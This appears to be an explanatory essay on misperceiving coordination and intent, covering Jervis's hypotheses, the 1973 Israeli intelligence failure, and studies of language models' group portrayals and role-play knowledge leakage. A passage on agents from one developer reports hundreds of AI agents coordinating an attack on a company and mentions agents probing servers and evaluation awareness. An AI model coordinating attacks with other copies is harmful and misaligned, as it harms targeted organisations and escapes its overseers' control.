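But the one-in-a-million figure is the chance that those three particular units would all misbehave, and any other three would have alarmed him just as much. With 200 units, he should expect an average of two incidents a week, and the chance of three or more in any given week is 32 per cent. A plan would not make those particular three likely either, because a planner could have chosen any of about 1.3 million sets of three.

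The observer may also remember only the most alarming week of the year. A given week has about a 5 per cent chance of five or more incidents, but the chance of at least one such week in a year is 94 per cent. The table shows how confident he would be that there was a plan after each comparison, if he started out 5 per cent sure.

| What the observer considers | Chance without a plan | Assumed chance with a plan | Resulting belief in a plan |
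|---|---|---|---|
| These three units misbehaved | 0.000001 | 0.9 | Over 99.9% |
| At least three of the 200 units misbehaved this week | 0.32 | 0.9 | 13% |
| At least five misbehaved in some week this year | 0.94 | 1 | 5% |

The first row is mistaken because it counts only three particular units when there is no plan, but any three when there is one. In the last row, he learns almost nothing, since a week that bad will probably occur in any year.

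Incidents can also cluster because many units are reacting to the same event. If a crisis triples each unit's weekly chance of an incident to 3 per cent, the chance of three or more incidents in a week rises to 94 per cent, even if no one planned them. An observer would have better evidence of coordination if several units moved just before an event that only their headquarters knew was coming.

### A joint attack that observers missed

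Observers can also fail to see a plan that exists. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel together on 6 October 1973, a date they had agreed on. Israeli intelligence officers knew that both armies had been massing, but explained each build-up separately. They took the Egyptian one for an exercise, and thought the Syrians were massing because they feared an Israeli attack after losing about a dozen aircraft in an air battle in September.

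In this case the coincidence was stronger evidence. Suppose each army had an innocent reason to mass its forces in one week out of ten, and these reasons were independent. The chance of both massing in any given week would then be 1 per cent. If a joint plan made it certain that both would mass, an observer who had put the chance of a plan at 5 per cent should have raised it to 84 per cent after seeing them do so. There were only two armies, and Israel was watching both from the start, so nobody had picked this pair out of hundreds after the event.

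The true figure would be lower if the same event could have alarmed both countries. Egypt had also held repeated exercises, which made another one seem normal. Still, it would be unsafe to always attribute a rival's actions to confusion, because a rival that is coordinating an attack will usually try to hide it.

### Seeing members of another group as alike

In a related error, the outgroup homogeneity effect, people see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own. Quattrone and Jones (1980) showed students at Princeton and Rutgers a video of a man making a choice, such as whether to wait alone or with other people, and told them he attended either their own university or the other one. The students then estimated how many people at his university would make the same choice. They generalised more from his choice when they were told he attended the other university, especially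 when they had no strong expectation about what students there would choose.

The Allied ambassadors in Tokyo similarly generalized from one minister to a whole government. But seeing people as alike is different from thinking they work together. Someone can believe that Princeton students all like the same music without believing that anyone coordinates their tastes.

Guinote and colleagues (2002) describe the outgroup homogeneity effect as "consistent, although not universal". It sometimes reverses when people identify strongly with their own group. In their first study, a more powerful and a less powerful group interacted and then judged each other. In the second, outside observers rated the same groups, and some of them didn't know which group had power. The results suggested that members of powerful groups actually differ more from one another than members of less powerful groups do.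 If so, a powerful group that sees a weaker one as more uniform may be partly right.

### Reading intention into ambiguous acts

To see a plan behind several incidents, an observer first has to think that people meant to cause them. *It's no accident* (Rosset, 2008) proposed that people assume every action is intentional unless further thought leads them to conclude otherwise. Rosset asked participants whether acts such as breaking a vase are usually intentional or accidental. Her main result, as reported in *Judging the intentionality of ambiguous action* (Eisenkoeck, 2019), was that participants with only 2.4 seconds to answer judged 22 per cent of usually accidental acts to be intentional, compared with 15 per cent for those with five seconds.

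Attempts to replicate this finding have had mixed results. Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow (2012, *Intentional Inferences are Not More Likely Than Unintentional Ones*) found that time pressure did not make people more likely to judge ambiguous actions intentional. Participants also responded faster and more consistently to unintentional actions than to intentional ones. Eisenkoeck counts the study as a partial replication because a difference appeared when Hughes and colleagues combined both kinds of ambiguous sentence.

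Eisenkoeck repeated the experiment online with 294 people. The table shows how often they judged each type of act to be intentional.

| Type of act | Example | Five seconds | 2.4 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly accidental | He sneezed from allergies | 5% | 12% |
| Usually accidental | She broke the vase | 27% | 32% |
| Usually intentional | He ripped the piece of paper | 73% | 68% |
| Clearly intentional | She baked a cake | 96% | 91% |

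The increase for usually accidental acts matches Rosset's result. However, time pressure moved all four averages towards 50 per cent, as would happen if hurried people sometimes clicked at random. Random clicking explains Rosset's data less well, because both her groups judged clearly intentional acts to be intentional 98 per cent of the time.

Moore and Pope (2014) showed people videos of a finger moving on a key and asked whether its owner had pressed the key or a hidden mechanism had pulled the finger down. The mechanism had pulled it every time, but people judged 64 per cent of the movements to be intentional. The experimenters had told them that both could happen, so someone who couldn't tell the difference might reasonably have said "intentional" about half the time.

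Grammar may also affect these judgements. In *Syntax and intentionality*, Strickland, Fisher and colleagues (2014) found that time pressure made people more likely to see intention in the grammatical subject of a sentence, but less likely to see it in the object. This could matter for international news, since a headline such as "Moscow shoots down American plane" makes a whole government the subject, even though a few officers made the decision.

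Belief in conspiracy theories comes closer to what Hypothesis 9 describes, because such theories attribute events to a hidden joint plan. In *Intention Seekers*, Brotherton and French (2015) asked students to read twelve ambiguous sentences, describe what they imagined, and then say whether each act was deliberate. Among the 86 students analysed, those who saw more acts as deliberate also agreed slightly more with conspiracy theories. The correlation was 0.22, so each measure accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the other.

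### How language models portray groups

People judge outgroups from the standpoint of their own group. It is less clear which group a language model would treat as its own, although its training text contains many sentences about "us" and "them". In *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) had 56 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Almost all the models that had not been trained to follow instructions, and some that had, associated the ingroup with positive qualities and outgroups with negative ones. This is evidence of favouritism, but a model could favour one group without portraying the others as uniform.

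*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024) tested uniformity more directly by comparing answers from people in various groups with answers four models gave on their behalf. The models' answers varied less than people's on every question and by nearly every measure. For each scenario, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to use only three of the five multiple-choice options across 100 responses. Both models are now old, so these figures may not apply to current ones.

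A model might give such uniform answers because its training led it to treat the group as uniform, or because it tends to repeat itself. A researcher could test this by asking the model what percentage of the group would choose each option. If it gave a realistic spread, its repeated answers would not reliably show how it represents the group.

Comparisons between groups are more informative, because a model's general tendency to repeat itself should affect its descriptions of every group. According to the survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), Lee and colleagues (2024) found that models described subordinate groups, particularly racial ones, more uniformly than dominant groups. Unlike a person's outgroup bias, this pattern could come directly from training text that contains fewer descriptions of some groups, or more stereotyped ones.

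*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) describes another way models make populations look uniform. When a prompt doesn't specify who the people are, models tend to write about the majority and leave minorities out.

These studies concern similarity rather than coordination. To test whether a model infers plans where there are none, a researcher could randomly generate incidents for 200 units. The model would then estimate the chance that the units share a plan, once from the full record and once from the three most striking incidents. A model told how those three were selected should not be much more confident of a plan when it sees only them than when it sees the full record.

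### Many agents from one developer

People may also overestimate how united a developer's AI agents are, though this is inferred from how agents work, not measured. A developer can run thousands of copies of one model at once, each with its own context window, and customers write many of the copies' instructions. One copy might negotiate for a buyer while another negotiates for the seller. If an agent probes someone's server, its action does not show that the developer ordered it, just as a consul's proclamation in Samoa did not show what the US government wanted.

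Copies of a model can also behave alike without communicating, because they share the same training. If a model makes a particular mistake once in every 10,000 tasks, and its copies carry out a million tasks a day, that mistake will occur about 100 times on an average day. People who compared these cases could easily take them for a coordinated campaign, even if the copies had never communicated.

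But this shared training may make agents more alike than the officials of any government, so a harmful tendency in one copy is a reason to expect it in others. Agents that can exchange messages can also coordinate, as hundreds of OpenAI's agents did when they attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

Researchers can also read too much intention into what a single model does, according to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). In one of its examples, a study showed models transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation. The researchers concluded that models can tell when they are being evaluated, and called this "evaluation awareness". But a model that can classify a transcript when asked may not notice, unprompted, that it is being tested.

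To find out whether agents are following a joint plan, investigators need more evidence than similar acts. They can look for messages between the agents, or check whether an agent behaves differently when it cannot see what the others have done.

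## Fitting new evidence to an existing image of a rival

Someone who already thinks a rival is hostile will more readily see a plan behind a few scattered incidents. Jervis's Hypothesis 1 is that decision-makers tend to fit new information into the theories and images they already hold. He added that a theory has more influence when the information is ambiguous and when the person is more confident in it.

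Some of his evidence came from the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman, who showed people playing cards very briefly. A few cards were the wrong colour, such as a red spade. People took longer to recognise these cards than normal ones, and sometimes mistook them for normal ones. Once they had correctly identified one odd card, they recognised others much faster.

According to Hypothesis 2, scholars and decision-makers are more likely to hold on to an established view for too long than to give it up too easily. They also tend to form the view too early. *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag 1999) describes an experiment in which about 90 people watched blurred pictures come slowly into focus. The pictures ended equally sharp for everyone but started at different levels of blur. Fewer than a quarter of the people who started with a severe blur ever identified the pictures correctly,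 compared with more than half of those who started with a slight blur. Early guesses seem to have made it harder for people to recognize the pictures as they sharpened.

### Why some rigidity is reasonable

Jervis thought that fitting facts to a theory could be rational, because people need theories to interpret facts at all and no theory accounts for every fact. In 1795 the French astronomer Lalande saw Neptune, which astronomers did not discover until 1846, and took it for a star. When it seemed to have moved, he crossed out one observation, put a question mark beside the other and carried on, because he knew that stars don't move like that.

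Lalande's mistake is famous because the odd reading turned out to matter. Most odd readings are errors, and few people remember the astronomers who rightly ignored them. Hypothesis 2 is hard to test on diplomatic history because historians similarly write far more about warnings that leaders wrongly dismissed than about false alarms they were right to dismiss. Leaders also have more reason than astronomers to be cautious, because the rival may be trying to deceive them.

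Being right does not show that someone was open-minded. Jervis made this point about Churchill and Chamberlain, and about Robert Coulondre, the French ambassador in Berlin in 1939. Coulondre had served in Moscow and dreaded a deal between Hitler and Stalin, and he reported each new sign of one to Paris. He was right, but Jervis found little difference between how he and the British ambassador, Nevile Henderson, selected evidence.

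### Weighing evidence and misreading it

Relying on an existing belief is therefore not enough to make someone biased. Bayes' rule shows where the belief should and should not have an effect:

new odds of hostility = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the rival is hostile ÷ chance if it is peaceful)

A leader's existing belief about a rival belongs in his starting odds that the rival is hostile. Two leaders with different starting odds can read the same report correctly and still disagree. But if they agree about how hostile and peaceful rivals behave, the report should move them both in the same direction. Assimilation becomes a bias when a leader also treats the report as stronger evidence of hostility because he has already decided that the rival is hostile.

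Rabin and Schrag explain the difference with a teacher marking an unclear exam answer. Suppose she is 80 per cent sure that a student knows the material, and that students who know it and students who don't are equally likely to give this answer. She can reasonably give him the benefit of the doubt, but she has learned nothing about him from the answer, so she should remain 80 per cent sure. If she marks the answer as correct and then treats the mark as new evidence, she counts her own opinion twice. If she thinks a student who knows the material is four times as likely to answer correctly as one who doesn't, this mistake will make her 94 per cent sure.

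The philosopher Karl Popper described a similar case. In 1919 he told the psychologist Alfred Adler about a child who did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler at once used the theory to explain the case, without having seen the child, and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler's experience was presumably now thousand-and-one-fold. He suspected that Adler had interpreted the earlier cases the same way and counted each as further confirmation.

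### How a wrong belief can sustain itself

Rabin and Schrag built a model of this error. When the model is applied to a rival, a leader starts out thinking the rival is equally likely to be hostile or peaceful. Each report he receives is right with probability *t*. Once he leans towards one view, there is a probability *q* that he misreads a report contradicting that view as confirming it. He reads confirming reports correctly. He does not know that he misreads any reports, and he otherwise follows Bayes' rule.

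Suppose that *t* is 0.6 and the rival is in fact peaceful, but the first report wrongly suggested hostility. Of the next 100 reports, about 40 will also suggest hostility. The other 60 will suggest peace, and he will misread a fraction *q* of them. The chance that any one report seems to confirm his mistake is therefore:

0.4 + 0.6*q*

More than half of the reports seem to confirm his view when *q* is greater than 1/6. With a *q* of 0.1, the share is 46 per cent, so the contrary reports will eventually change his mind. With a *q* of 0.25, it is 55 per cent. A run of contrary reports may still change his mind, but he may instead grow surer of his mistake indefinitely.

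In general, a wrong belief can last if *q* is greater than 1 − 1/(2*t*). The table gives the chance that the leader ends up certain of the wrong view, however many reports he receives.

| Chance of misreading a contrary report (*q*) | Reports right 60% of the time | Reports right 75% of the time | Reports right 60% of the time, and he starts 60% sure of the wrong view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 18% | 0% | 32% |
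| 0.33 | 26% | 0% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 13% | 72% |
| 0.75 | 38% | 22% | 89% |

Better reports help a great deal, but more reports of the same quality may not. A small initial prejudice can also do a lot of harm. When *q* is 0.33, starting out 60 per cent sure of the wrong view almost doubles the chance of ending up certain of it.

In the model, a biased leader's favoured view is still more likely to be true than false, if all you know is that he favours it. On average, though, he is too confident of it. A leader who has only recently changed his mind may not be confident enough, because he was misreading the evidence for his new view while he still held the old one.

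Rabin and Schrag assumed that *q* stays the same however sure the leader is, and admitted that this is unrealistic. They expected similar results if he overlooked contrary reports instead of misreading them, as the people watching blurred pictures may have done. But overlooking a report does less damage than counting it for the wrong side. With a *t* of 0.6, his mistake could sustain itself if he misread more than a sixth of contrary reports, but he would have to overlook more than a third of them for the same effect.

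Nobody knows the value of *q* for a real government, so the model shows the effects of the bias but not how common it is. In an experiment on financial advice, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues found support for the related idea that people use unclear signals to confirm what they already believe.

### Five reports, one at a time

According to Hypothesis 3, an established image survives contrary information more easily when it arrives bit by bit. Suppose a leader puts the odds that a rival is hostile at 9 to 1, which is 90 per cent. Five independent reports then arrive, each twice as likely if the rival is peaceful. The odds should fall to:

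9 ÷ 2⁵ = 9 ÷ 32 = 0.28

The leader should now think there is only a 22 per cent chance that the rival is hostile. Under Bayes' rule, this figure is the same whether the reports arrive together or over five months.

But he may treat each report as a minor exception when it arrives and count it as favouring peace by only 1.1 to 1. The odds then fall to 9 ÷ 1.1⁵, or 5.6, and he remains 85 per cent sure.

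| Reports received | Belief in hostility, full weight | Belief in hostility, each report discounted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 82% | 89% |
| 2 | 69% | 88% |
| 3 | 53% | 87% |
| 4 | 36% | 86% |
| 5 | 22% | 85% |

After the first report the two columns differ by only 7 points, so he and his advisers might not notice anything wrong. Jervis reasoned that each conflict with the existing view may be small enough to ignore, dismiss or treat as an exception. When the leader reads all the reports together, he can see more clearly that his image doesn't fit them.

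We cannot tell from his final belief alone that he was biased. If all five reports came from the same informant, they would count as only one, and a careful leader would still be 82 per cent sure of hostility, almost as sure as the biased leader. To tell the two leaders apart, a historian would need to know why each discounted the reports.

### Experiments on biased assimilation

Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published the best-known experiment in 1979. They recruited 48 undergraduates from 151 who had answered a questionnaire about capital punishment. Half supported it and believed it deterred crime, and half opposed it and doubted that it did. The students judged studies of deterrence, along with criticisms of those studies, and rated on a scale from −8 to +8 how their own views had changed. Supporters said they had become more favourable to capital punishment, and opponents less.

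Lord, Ross and Lepper accepted that a student could reasonably trust a study more if its result agreed with what she already had reason to believe. The mistake was to use that judgement as further support for the belief, as the teacher did with her own mark.

Scott Plous found a similar pattern in 1991 when he gave supporters and opponents of nuclear technology the same accounts of the Three Mile Island accident and of a false military alert. Of the supporters, 54 per cent became more favourable to the technology and 7 per cent less so, while 45 per cent of the opponents became more hostile and 7 per cent less so. The rest, roughly 40 to 50 per cent of each group, reported no change.

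Both experiments compared people who already disagreed, and they may have differed in other ways that affected how they interpreted the evidence. John Darley and Paget Gross avoided this problem in 1983 by creating the first impression themselves. They told 70 undergraduates about a nine-year-old girl and showed them a video of her playing, either in a comfortable suburb or in a poor part of a city. Half of each group then estimated her reading level. The other half first watched a second video, the same for both groups, in which she answered questions with mixed success.

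| What the students had seen | Estimated grade level, poor area | Estimated grade level, suburb | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 3.90 | 4.29 | 0.39 |
| Background and the girl's answers | 3.71 | 4.67 | 0.96 |

After seeing the same answers, one group lowered its estimate and the other raised its estimate. This is the better evidence of bias, because the groups differed only in what the experimenters had shown them. Reading was also the school subject with the weakest effect, according to Rabin and Schrag.

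A 1993 study by Arthur Miller and colleagues got more mixed results with the capital punishment experiment. One weakness of the original is that the students judged for themselves how far their views had moved. Someone who has just argued against a study may feel more convinced without having changed her opinion. In three large survey experiments published in 2018, one of them on capital punishment, Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock found that people's views moved slightly towards the evidence, whichever side they had started on.

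The experiments give good reason to think that people judge evidence partly by whether they like its conclusion. It is much less certain that contrary evidence usually strengthens their views. This matters for the two calculations because a leader who gives contrary reports too little weight will still change his mind eventually if enough of them arrive, but one who misreads them may not.

### Dulles and the Soviet Union

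*The belief system and national images* (Holsti, 1962) is the classic study of this error in a single leader, John Foster Dulles, US Secretary of State from 1953 to 1959. Holsti used "belief system" for a person's complete view of the world and "image" for one part of it, and argued that decision-makers act on their image of a situation rather than on the situation itself.

As political scientists usually summarise the result, Dulles's low opinion of the Soviet Union hardly changed even when he thought its behaviour had become less hostile. He attributed the better behaviour to Soviet weakness, so friendly acts could not count against his image of the country, though hostile acts could still confirm it.

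Holsti relied heavily on Dulles's public statements, which may exaggerate how rigid he was. American Heritage's *Which Way America Dulles Always Knew* describes Dulles in his televised speeches as stern and one-dimensional, but a politician may speak more simply than he thinks. Ullrich, in *American Perceptions of Destalinisation*, also finds that Dulles and President Eisenhower did eventually revise their perceptions of the Soviet Union, but only in 1956, after three years of change there following Stalin's death.

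Explaining concessions by weakness isn't absurd, either, since a weakened aggressor might well make them to gain time. If it would do so as often as a peaceful state, concessions are useless as evidence of intentions. But then Dulles should have been able to name something else that a peaceful Soviet Union would do and an aggressive one would not. If no possible behaviour could have counted as evidence of peaceful intentions, his image of the Soviet Union no longer depended on evidence.

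### What leaders and intelligence services look at

People may also reach different conclusions because they look at different evidence. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how British leaders judged Nazi Germany and how two American administrations judged the Soviet Union. She found that leaders relied on their own theories and on vivid personal experience, while intelligence services relied mainly on information about the rival's military forces, which they knew most about.

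In 1977, President Carter and his Secretary of State, Cyrus Vance, thought the Soviet Union was at worst opportunistic. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was more sceptical. When Soviet forces helped Ethiopia in 1978, Brzezinski saw the intervention as part of a larger design, but Carter and Vance did not. The invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 convinced Carter that Soviet aims were expansionist, while Vance thought the motive was mainly defensive.

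Carter had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, six months earlier and believed they had reached a frank understanding. He took Brezhnev's explanation of the invasion as an insult to his intelligence. Yarhi-Milo cites Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Stein's argument that Carter exaggerated how far the Soviet action was aimed at him personally, which would be an example of self-as-target bias.

While Ronald Reagan was president, the Soviet Union accepted unequal cuts in medium-range missiles, began to leave Afghanistan and proposed competitive elections at home. Reagan and his Secretary of State, George Shultz, changed their minds about Soviet intentions during 1987 and 1988. Reagan gave great weight to his four summit meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev, whom he came to see as a friend. His Secretary of Defense, Caspar Weinberger, had much less contact with Soviet leaders and found none of the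 Soviet moves reassuring. As late as 1990, he wrote that they did not mean Moscow had given up its "long-term aggressive designs".

Reagan's change of mind fits Hypothesis 3 because several striking Soviet moves came close together. But these moves were also larger than earlier ones, so they might have persuaded him even if they had come years apart.

The intelligence services reasoned differently. In the late 1970s, American agencies that thought Soviet forces were stronger also thought Soviet intentions were more aggressive. In the 1980s the agencies overestimated those forces, and Yarhi-Milo thinks this helped lead them to overstate Soviet hostility. Jervis cites a similar result from business. When DeWitt Dearborn and Herbert Simon gave executives from sales, accounting and production the same case and asked what would be best for the whole company, the executives' answers largely reflected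 their own departments.

Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish who judged Soviet intentions correctly, so her study shows differences in what people paid attention to, not errors. Carter and Vance had similar views in 1977, but by late 1979 Carter was already more distrustful, and they may have had different theories of what a Soviet invasion of a neighboring country meant. Both could therefore have followed Bayes' rule and still disagreed. Weinberger's case looks more like bias, because he gave no weight to a series of concessions that a hostile Soviet Union would have had strong reason to avoid.

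### The Israeli intelligence failure of 1973

Before Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October 1973, Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Israelis later called this theory "the Concept". It was based on good information about Egyptian thinking, and for a time it was correct. But in the autumn of 1972, President Anwar Sadat decided to fight a limited war without waiting for the aircraft.

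In the spring of 1973 Egypt appeared to be preparing for war. Israel called up some reserves, although its intelligence chiefs thought an attack unlikely. No attack came, which increased confidence in the Concept but was weak evidence for it, because Sadat could have been planning a war for later in the year.

By the beginning of October the signs were accumulating.

| Evidence | How Israeli intelligence explained it |
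|---|---|
| Egyptian forces massed along the Suez Canal | Egypt was holding another exercise |
| Syrian forces massed near the Golan Heights | Syria feared an Israeli attack, and would not start a war alone |
| On 4 and 5 October, Soviet families hurriedly left both countries | There were several possible reasons, such as a quarrel between Moscow and the Arab states |

Egypt used the exercise as a disguise, which made each sign less informative. In terms of Rabin and Schrag's model, deception lowers *t*, the probability that a report is right. If *t* is only 55 per cent, a wrong belief can sustain itself once the analyst misreads more than one in eleven of the reports that contradict it.

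The Soviet departure was harder to explain away. Suppose an analyst had put the chance of war at 5 per cent, and thought such an evacuation ten times as likely before a war as at any other time. The evacuation alone should have raised his estimate to 34 per cent. That would be ample reason to call up the reserves, since a surprise attack would do far more harm than a needless mobilisation. Intelligence chiefs still rated war as improbable on 5 October.

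Not every Israeli analyst made this mistake. At the start of October, Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, an intelligence officer in the army's Southern Command, wrote that the Egyptian exercise might be cover for an attack. His superior did not pass the assessment on to headquarters. So the failure came partly from how the organisation handled disagreement, not only from individual errors in reasoning.

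Hindsight bias also makes the signs look clearer than they were. An analyst who had dismissed similar reports in the spring had been right. Because of the earlier signs, the army put its regular forces on high alert on 5 October. But the government did not call up the reserves on a large scale until the next morning, after a well-placed Egyptian source had warned that war would begin that day. The attack started at about two that afternoon.

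## Whether language models confuse their own knowledge with others'

Investigators of the 1973 failure had to judge what an Israeli analyst could have concluded without knowing that war was coming. A language model has a similar task when it explains something to a beginner or writes lines for a character who has not heard a secret. In either case, it may show the curse of knowledge.

### Why a model might or might not have the bias

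Language models may learn by imitation to misjudge readers in the same direction people do. Developers train them to predict human writing, which includes instructions that skip steps and e-mails whose tone the reader can't hear.

The training text also contains the right answers to tests of false belief, because psychologists have written about these tests at length. Developers then train models further to answer questions correctly. A model might therefore give the textbook answer on any test that resembles a published one, however it behaves in other situations.

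A model could also fail in a way that people don't, because all the text in its context window can influence its output. If a developer puts a secret there and asks the model to speak as someone who hasn't heard it, only the model's training keeps the secret out of the reply. Deleting the secret from the context window should prevent such leaks, a fix that isn't possible with a person's memory.

### The displacement task

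In a study published in *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), Nutchanon Yongsatianchot gave the displacement task to OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. In this task, people who know where the violin is think Vicki is more likely to look there. Yongsatianchot ran 1,350 trials, varying the names, objects and colours.

In every version, GPT-5 assigned a probability of about 100 per cent to the container where the girl had left her violin. Telling it the violin's real location did not change its answer, so it showed no curse of knowledge. People in the original study assigned that container between 59 and 71 per cent.

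The two older models made mistakes, but not the mistake people make. GPT-4o-mini assigned the correct container a probability of only 12 to 35 per cent, and seemed to answer where the violin might be rather than where the girl would look. GPT-4o assigned it 43 per cent when the prompt left out the violin's real location and about 77 per cent when the prompt included it, whereas the curse of knowledge predicts that including the location would lower the probability. None of the three models' results therefore supports the idea that models simply imitate human judgements on this task.

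GPT-5 may have done well because it had already learned the answer. The task dates from 2007, and changing the names and colours does little to disguise it. When Yongsatianchot asked the models to predict how an average person would respond, GPT-5 cited research findings in 46 to 62 per cent of its reasoning traces (the working a model writes before its answer). One such finding was that 80 to 90 per cent of people choose the original container. These findings mostly came from simpler tests with two containers, and GPT-5's predictions of 80 to 85 per cent were too high for this task.

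The traces show that GPT-5 connected the task with published psychology. They come from a different question, so they don't show that it recalled the answer when it did the task. A story with no close published counterpart would be a better test.

Models can also know about a human error without making it. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) compared models with people on visual illusions, using tasks such as judging which of two lines is longer. In their own answers, Opus, Sol and Gemini showed 1, 8 and 20 per cent of the human effect, but when they estimated how people would answer, they showed 76, 65 and 85 per cent. When prompted to answer as a young adult, however, Gemini went from 20 to 84 per cent in its own answers. A model that shows little bias under one prompt may therefore show a large bias under another.

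### Characters who reveal what they could not have heard

In computer games and simulations, software often keeps a record of everything that happens and of who can perceive it. It passes this record to a language model, which speaks as one of the characters. The model's context window then contains facts that its character should not know.

*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tests whether a model playing a character uses facts the character doesn't know. In one scene, a character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse. When a companion asks what the mechanics said, the character should be unable to answer.

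A model might name the warehouse by luck, so Zhang gave each of 480 scenes a twin that differed only in the hidden fact. A reply uses a fact if it names the object or the place. The measure is:

net use = share of replies using the scene's own fact − share using the twin's fact

Suppose a model produces these four replies:

| Hidden fact | Reply | Own fact | Twin's fact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
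| Pair 1: the glove is in the church | The glove is in the church | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Pair 1: the broom is in the stairwell | The broom is in the stairwell | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Pair 2: the mirror is in the warehouse | Try the warehouse | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Pair 2: the letter is in the basement | Try the warehouse | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Net use is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1) / 4, or 50 percentage points. Three of the four replies (75 per cent) use the scene's own fact, but in the second pair the model gives the same answer whatever the hidden fact is, so that pair's two scores cancel. In the first pair, which is real, the model Qwen3.5-9B mentioned the glove in one version and the broom in the other, although the record marked the speech as inaudible to its character.

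Zhang tested 11 open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. Net use was 67 points for speech in a language the character did not know and 72 points for speech the character could not hear. Every model scored above 45 points in both cases. When Zhang replaced the speech with noise, almost no replies named the hidden fact. Net use was 53 points when the companion asked only whether the character had caught what was said, so characters also revealed a good deal without being asked to.

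In separate prompts, Zhang asked the models whether the character could hear and understand the speech. Ten of the 11 correctly judged whether the character understood the language in at least 87 per cent of scenes, and net use was still 68 points in the scenes they judged correctly. The other model, GLM-4.7-Flash, always answered that the character understood. Two models also often misread the marker for inaudible speech. Misreading therefore explains part of the leakage in a few models, but little of it in most.

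The problem went beyond speech. In a second set of scenes, net use was 61 points for actions the character could not see and 72 points for private messages sent to someone else.

### Newer models and the format of the input

Five of the six proprietary models that Zhang tested rarely used hidden content. GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 all stayed at or below 9 points, no matter how the record stated what the character could perceive. About 99 per cent of the time, they still passed on speech that the character had understood, so they did not avoid hidden content by withholding everything.

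Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the exception, with a net use of 26 points when the record only listed the character's languages, which fell to 3 when Zhang allowed the model more reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model, scored 71 and 78 points in the two main tests, so size alone does not prevent the leak. Extra reasoning did not help most of the smaller open-weight models.

These low rates sometimes depended on the input format. Zhang had used two formats, which differed in the general instructions, the description of the character, the layout of the scene record and the question. Some models did well in one and badly in the other, so Zhang swapped features between the formats in scenes with inaudible speech.

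| Model | What changed | Net use before | Net use after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | Layout of the scene record | 0 | 62 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Description of the character | 9 | 68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | All four features | 0 | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | All four features | 0.5 | 13 |

The other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1 point after all four changes. Training can evidently teach a model to keep a character from stating hidden facts, but in some models this works only with certain formats. A developer who tests a single format could easily and wrongly conclude that a model is safe to use.

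Zhang suggests that the leak may come from fiction, where authors often translate foreign speech for the reader and mention things a character failed to notice. A model may therefore continue a scene as an author who can see everything. When Zhang asked the open-weight models to write the character's line as the scene's author, net use was 76 and 81 points, compared with 82 and 87 in role-play with the same question. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the hidden fact was in the context window both times.

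### Taking the hidden fact out

The most reliable solution was to filter the record before the model received it. Zhang's software kept the events the character could perceive and replaced each of the others with what the character could still observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away." Across the open-weight models, average net use fell from 61 points to zero. Characters still reported what they were allowed to know as often as before.

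Deleting the whole event also stopped the leak, but characters then mentioned its visible part only 32 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent under the filter. In another method, the model listed what the character could perceive, then answered from the list. This reduced net use by about 65 per cent on average, but it failed when the list included the hidden fact. For speech in an unknown language, 91 per cent of GLM-4.7-Flash's lists included it.

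Telling a model to disregard a fact can move its answer further from the one it would give if it had never seen the fact. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) asked GPT-4.1 and a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They compared the answers with those the same models gave when the prompt left out the person's race and gender. Including race and gender changed Qwen's odds of saying "yes" by a factor of about 4 on average. When the prompt also told Qwen to answer as if it did not know them, its odds differed by a factor of more than 200 from its odds when they were left out.

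The models could get the uninformed answer by sending an edited question to a fresh copy of themselves. Like Zhang's filter, this works because the copy never receives the fact. Both methods work only if someone knows which facts to remove. A game records who heard what, but software that explains a contract to a customer has no record of what the customer understands. A filter also can't remove what a model learned in training.

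### Stating what someone knows and respecting it

*SimpleToM* (2024) had already tested models on short everyday stories in which one person lacks some information. The models were much better at saying what the person knew than at using that knowledge to predict or judge the person's behavior.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) defines this gap as a model's accuracy on questions about mental states minus its accuracy on questions that require applying them. A model that scores 95 per cent on the first kind and 60 per cent on the second has a gap of 35 points. A model that scores 40 per cent on both has no gap but is worse at both, so the gap means little without the two accuracies. The second kind of question also requires other knowledge. To predict that a shopper will buy sour milk, a model has to infer that he can't tell it is sour, and also use the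 fact that people buy milk they believe is fresh.

The test itself can create part of the gap. *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses the Director Task, which psychologists designed to test whether people consider what someone else can see. Each model sees a picture of numbered blocks on a table, with a director on the far side and a partition hiding the largest block from the director. The director says "move the largest block", and the model should choose the largest one the director can see.

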